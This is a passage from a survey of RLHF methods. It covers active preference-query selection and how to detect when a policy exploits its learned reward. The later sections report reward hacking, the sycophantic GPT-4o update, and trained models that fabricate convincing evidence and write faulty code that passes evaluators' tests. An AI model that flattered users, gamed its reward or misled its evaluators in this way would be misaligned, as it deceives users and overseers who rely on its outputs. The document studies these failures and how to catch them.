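| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Fixed pairing of a large and a small Qwen model | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, all three established criteria did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with other excellent responses, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. Quality-gap selection worked much better. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

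Much of the improvement comes from a chat benchmark, but without it DRTS still averages 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were somewhat lower, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

The fixed pairing in the last row always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's response as better. It needs no labels, yet it gave the largest DPO gain, which suggests that most of the benefit for DPO comes from the quality gap between the responses rather than from learning which comparisons to ask about. The developers of Olmo 3 built about half of their preference pairs on the same principle. But the fixed pairing was much worse than random selection for training a reward model, where variety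 seems to matter more.

The advantage of quality-gap selection also depends on the training method. DRTS led random selection by 0.081 with DPO, but its lead was smaller with IPO and SimPO, two other ways to train a language model directly on labels. With IPO, DRTS gave a gain of 0.158 and random selection 0.123, a lead of 0.035. With SimPO, the gains were 0.181 and 0.166, and the lead of 0.015 is no larger than the usual variation between SimPO runs.

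The saving in labels doesn't account for the earlier preference data or the computing the method needed. The ensemble was built on a reward model that had already learned from other preference data, so the system could recognise many good and bad responses before its first query. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop. Using only the five largest and five smallest models kept most of the benefit with a third as many responses.

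### No consistent gain in online DPO

In online DPO, the model being trained writes both responses in each pair. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in this setting with four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The datasets covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples each. The labels came from judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

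Their active method first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the quantity β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] from DPO's loss. Oh and colleagues call the method uncertainty-based, but its second step favors a large gap, much as DeltaUCB does.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of model, dataset and judge. Nearly all the combinations had three runs of each method, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With judges from the GPT-5 family, however, random selection won all six comparisons, in one case by 85% to 66%.

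Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle to choose queries and update the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time could be worthwhile if experts supplied the labels and active selection needed fewer of them, but here it did not reduce the number of labels needed.

The clearest benefit of active selection was some protection against collapse, in which a model loses general ability while its win rate with the judge stays high or even rises. When Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained for harmlessness with random queries, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the four judges. With active selection, it barely changed. The runs behind these averages differed widely, because some collapsed and others did not. On general instructions, with a different judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points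 with either method, and in another setting only the active method led to a collapse. Three runs per setting are too few to show how often active selection prevents collapse.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained model | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Source of responses | The model being trained | 30 other models | The model being trained |
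| What the labels train | A reward model, which trains the language model | The language model, by DPO, or a separate reward model | The language model, by DPO |
| Criterion that the study favoured or tested | Disagreement between heads | Large quality gap | Unpredictable prompts, then large gap in implicit reward |
| Baseline | Offline training | Random pairs from the same 30 models | Random pairs in online DPO |

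The two studies disagree partly because their baselines differ. The tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues includes the benefit of frequent updates on fresh responses. Oh and colleagues gave that benefit to both of their methods, so their experiment measured only the effect of query selection.

Whether active selection pays off probably depends most on whether the labels train a reward model or the language model itself. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, the infomax rule did about as well as random selection for a reward model, but gave only a third of random selection's gain with DPO. With a reward model, researchers can collect a label for one pair and train the language model on another, whereas DPO trains the language model on the labeled pair itself. Asghari and colleagues, who used a reward model, collected labels for the pair with the most disagreement, but did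 much of the language model's training on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.

This doesn't explain why the gap-seeking rule of Oh and colleagues failed in online DPO, where large gaps ought to help. It may have failed because the responses came from one model and were likely to be similar in quality, whereas 30 models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses. When Melikidze and colleagues limited their pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. This shows that DRTS needs variety, but they didn't try random selection on the smaller pool, so we don't know whether DRTS would still beat it there.

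How a system estimates the gap may also matter. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model that was good from the start. In DPO, implicit rewards are all zero at the start and later reflect how training has changed the model's probabilities, so a large implicit gap may not mean a large gap in quality. Other selection criteria for online DPO could also behave differently. One baseline in *CoAct* (2026) does the reverse, picking the pairs whose preferences are hardest for the model to predict.

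Model size is a weaker explanation, because the three studies used models of similar size and the 7-billion-parameter model in the study by Oh and colleagues also did better with random queries. None of the studies tested a model close in size to the leading models. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models may have even less to gain from active selection because they have already learned so much, but leave the question open.

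No study varied all these factors together, so these explanations are inferred from separate experiments. They suggest that a developer who trains a reward model with expensive labels has good reason to try requesting labels where an ensemble disagrees. A developer who uses DPO would probably gain more by first collecting responses of very different quality, and random selection is a sensible default for online DPO.

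### What theory guarantees

Mathematical results can show a method's label complexity, the number of labels it needs, under stated assumptions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system has a fixed collection of pairs. The aim is to predict the better response in every pair, with a high probability of making no mistakes.

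Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, so they gave the same number whether the pairs were easy or hard. Zhao and Jun proved the first guarantee for this problem that depends on the actual pairs. Its leading term is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of [variance of the estimated lead under λ / lead²],

where a pair's lead is the difference between its two rewards and λ is the share of the labels spent on each pair. If a pair's lead is half as large, it needs about four times as many labels. They also proved that no reliable method can improve on this term by more than logarithmic factors and a constant. The constant grows about 16-fold if the largest lead rises from 2 to 5, so the result is much tighter when no pair is very one-sided.

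They also propose a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the highest value of

D − |estimated lead|,

where D is half the width of the confidence interval around the estimate. The rule ignores a pair once its interval no longer includes zero, because the winner is then clear. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, one with a lead of 0.1 and the rest with a lead of 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this rule needs about 200 labels. A rule that looks only at the width of the intervals needs about 10,000, because it keeps asking about pairs whose winner it already knows.

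This favours near-ties, whereas Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from pairs with large gaps. The two findings are compatible because they concern different goals. A system that must get every pair right has to use its labels on the hard ones, while DPO needs clear examples of better and worse text. The proof also assumes that the system can ask about the same near-tie many times and that the errors in the answers are independent, which isn't realistic with one person.

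With earlier online methods, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 10 lower than its rival's wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it takes a great many labels to learn the size of a large gap. In *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of labels their algorithm, SE-POPO, needs grows only polynomially with the range. This matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where one response can be far better than another.

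Zhao and Jun's guarantee covers the reward model, not the language model trained against it. They do not establish how much a more accurate reward model improves the resulting language model.

### How far the results apply to people

The simulated respondents simplified the problem in ways that could favour active selection. In the study by Asghari and colleagues, the respondent followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the learning system used the same formula. The same program supplied the labels and graded the final model, so a higher win rate shows a better fit to that program. In the study by Melikidze and colleagues, the respondent picked the higher-scoring response, however small the difference. Neither simulation included fatigue from difficult comparisons. Pairs with a large quality gap should be easier for people to judge, so quality-gap selection may carry over to human respondents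 better than criteria that favour close calls.

Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on human labels that Anthropic had already collected. The system chose which labels to use, in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on its choices predicted the remaining labels more accurately than those trained on random queries or on queries from four other selection methods. Two AI judges also found them better at picking the best of eight new responses, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. A recorded dataset can't show how people would react to a stream of harder questions, because the labelers had answered every question before the system chose any.

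*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used human annotators to label hate speech on TikTok, not to compare responses. None of its four selection criteria reliably beat random selection, whether people or language models supplied the labels. Choosing the examples that were hardest for the classifier to predict gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only by a small margin.

That study also compared saving human labels with replacing them. It cost $44 to get 530 actively chosen human labels, while a language model labelled about 25,000 examples for $29. The model's labels produced a clearly better classifier in three of four cases and a comparable one in the fourth. Preference queries may be harder to automate, since AI judges have their own biases and are poor at predicting one person's taste. Active selection is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when only people can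 give the answer and each answer is expensive.

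## Detecting when a policy exploits the learned reward

Even carefully chosen queries cover only a small part of what a policy can do. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and it rates some behaviour too high and some too low. These errors don't cancel out, because training makes overrated behaviour more common and underrated behaviour rarer. The predicted reward keeps rising while the behaviour stops improving or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

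### How optimisation picks out the errors

Suppose the reward model's estimate is the true reward plus a random error, and both vary by the same amount. If a system picks a response whose estimate is 2 above average, its true reward will be only about 1 above average, because half of the lead is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed rewards and errors:

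expected true lead = estimated lead × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

With errors like these, the true reward is lower than the reward model predicts, but more optimisation still raises it. The true reward starts to fall only if the errors change as the policy moves away from the behaviour that people judged. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may rate length itself highly, and the policy may end up writing answers much longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

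Ibarz and colleagues documented policies exploiting the learned reward in Atari games. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the labels were still coming in, even though a finished reward model ought to make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed.

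A well-known language-model example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

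The overrated feature can also be trivial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper, describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### The curve measured in 2022

Researchers can't see when optimisation starts to do harm unless they know the true reward at every stage, which would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and graded the results with the large one.

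One of their two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Its divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. The first term is the gain from choosing better responses, and the second is the growing reduction caused by the reward model's errors. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the net gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance the net gain is zero, and beyond it the responses are worse than the starting model's.

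With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Responses to choose from (n) | Divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

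For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not help, but training once on four times as many labels helped substantially.

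In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing a policy for drifting from its starting point worked like stopping training early. A policy at a given divergence had the same true reward whether or not training had included the penalty. This is their most awkward result for standard practice, though they caution that it may depend on their training settings.

### What later work confirmed and revised

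Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true reward. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In an idealised model where the true rewards of responses are normally distributed, they proved that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

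√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more divergence brings more risk but no more gain. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.69 to log M, so it justifies only about that much extra divergence. In best-of-n sampling, this means choosing from about twice as many responses.

They tested the rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. For the smallest of their three learned reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √log M fit significantly better for the two larger models with error-free labels. Taken at face value, the formula implies that increasing the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%.

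This is discouraging for fixing a reward model by collecting more labels of the same kind. But the proof assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, so it doesn't rule out that active selection improves the model more per label. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they didn't use human labels.

A limit on divergence also protects less than it seems to. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), severe overoptimisation routinely occurs even under strict limits, because a change such as a flattering tone adds very little divergence. If a model already flatters in one response out of ten, switching to flattering every time produces a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. This is below the divergence of 4 at which the gain from best-of-n peaks in the table above.

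### Errors that more queries can repair

If the reward model overrates behaviour only because nobody has judged it, showing that behaviour to people should solve the problem. The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues support this, since they found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued during training, scores sometimes dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, but the exploit then appeared in the clips and respondents could judge it worse. The endless Pong rallies of 2017 fit the same explanation, because all the labels were collected at the start.

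Gao and colleagues estimated how much fresh labels might help language models. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final reward rises by

βd log k.

Using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4βd. They did not test this and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

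### Errors that more queries cannot repair

More labels don't help if respondents approve of the wrong thing. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of respondents prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting a hundred thousand labels would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. If the starting model agrees with such users 20% of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty weight of 0.1 agrees about 94% of the time.

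Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). With light optimisation, a model becomes more sycophantic if the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average learned reward than its correcting replies. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can make the model more sycophantic even if correcting replies have a higher average. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

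Checking whether respondents agree may not reveal such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who label under the same conditions may all be biased in the same direction.

Respondents may also be unable to see the fault, as with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect in text and code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

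| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from human judgments of the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazy.

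When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause. The programming result is less direct evidence about preference queries, because its reward came from two tests chosen to imitate how people check code rather than from a learned reward model. The time limits also matter, since three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

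A developer who finds a suspicious habit in a policy can identify the kind of error by asking respondents about the habit directly. If they reject it, the reward model lacked labels for that behaviour. If they approve of it, the developer can give a few of them more time, better tools or the correct answer, and ask again. If those respondents change their minds, they couldn't see the fault from the original question. If they still approve, either people really want the behaviour or the developer needs a standard other than their preferences.

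### Five checks, in order

The checks begin with the reward model, move on to the policy, and end with faults that respondents themselves may miss.

| Check | Bad result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out labels from the current policy | The reward model predicts them much less accurately than it predicts older labels | Ask again, and train on new labels about current behaviour |
| 2. Agreement across reward models | Their scores for the policy's outputs spread apart during training | Ask about the outputs they disagree on, and restrain optimisation until the answers arrive |
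| 3. Fresh human comparisons with an earlier policy | Predicted reward rises while the win rate stalls or falls | Restrain optimisation by returning to the best earlier policy, then stop sooner or raise the penalty |
| 4. Independent measures of the task | People approve more often but the measure doesn't improve | Change the question |
| 5. Reading samples | A new habit that no existing measure tracks | Hold the release, ask people about the habit and build a measure of it |

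**Held-out labels.** The developer can test the reward model on new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs, keeping these labels out of training. Labels set aside from an earlier batch are not a substitute, because they describe the same old behaviour as the rest of that batch. Christiano and colleagues held back labels of this kind, over a third for each of their networks, to control overfitting. With 400 new labels, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The reward model need not reach perfect accuracy, because people often disagree about two outputs from the same model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends checking calibration. When the reward model gives one output a 90% chance of winning, that output should win about nine times in ten.

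**Agreement across reward models.** The developer scores the policy's latest outputs with an ensemble of reward models. This takes no human time, so it can run throughout training. Disagreement suggests that the policy has reached behaviour the labels don't cover. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since the models can share mistakes, and ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. A stress test can expose some shared mistakes. The developer changes an output in a way that shouldn't matter, such as by adding an apology or a compliment, and checks whether the scores rise. If they do, the developer should show people both versions in the next query.

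Respondents choose between outputs from the new policy and an earlier one without knowing which is which. If the reward model scores the new policy's output 1 point higher on every prompt, the new policy should win 73% of the time. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of only 0.2 points, so most of the predicted gain would not be real. The win rate is more reliable than the predicted reward even when training includes a penalty for drifting. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty widened the gap between predicted and true reward.

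**Independent measures** are results that don't depend on the respondents' opinion, such as hidden tests for a program, answers checked by experts without a time limit, or the score in a game. They should cover general abilities as well as the trained task, because a model can lose those while still satisfying its judge. If approval and the measure diverge, the developer can show respondents a second camera angle, supply test cases or ask about accuracy separately. OpenAI fixed the robot hand this way, by adding lines to the scene that made depth visible. For flattery, Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising.

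Some mismatches between the learned reward and the game score are harmless. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one against the other over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. On Qbert, the reward learned from human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

Automatic lie detectors are not yet a reliable independent measure. Wen and colleagues tested one that uses a model's internal activity. It had detected faulty code almost perfectly from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on their own model, which nobody had deliberately trained to mislead.

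**Reading samples.** A person reads randomly chosen outputs and those with the highest predicted reward, looking for anything that has become more common. The GPT-4o update shows why this matters even when other results are good. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It has since said it will add one and will block a launch over testers' concerns even when the test results are good.

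Reading a policy's outputs works best for finding faults that are obvious once someone looks, such as padding or repeated apologies. It can't rule out the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found, because a developer who skims one may be fooled just as the respondents were.
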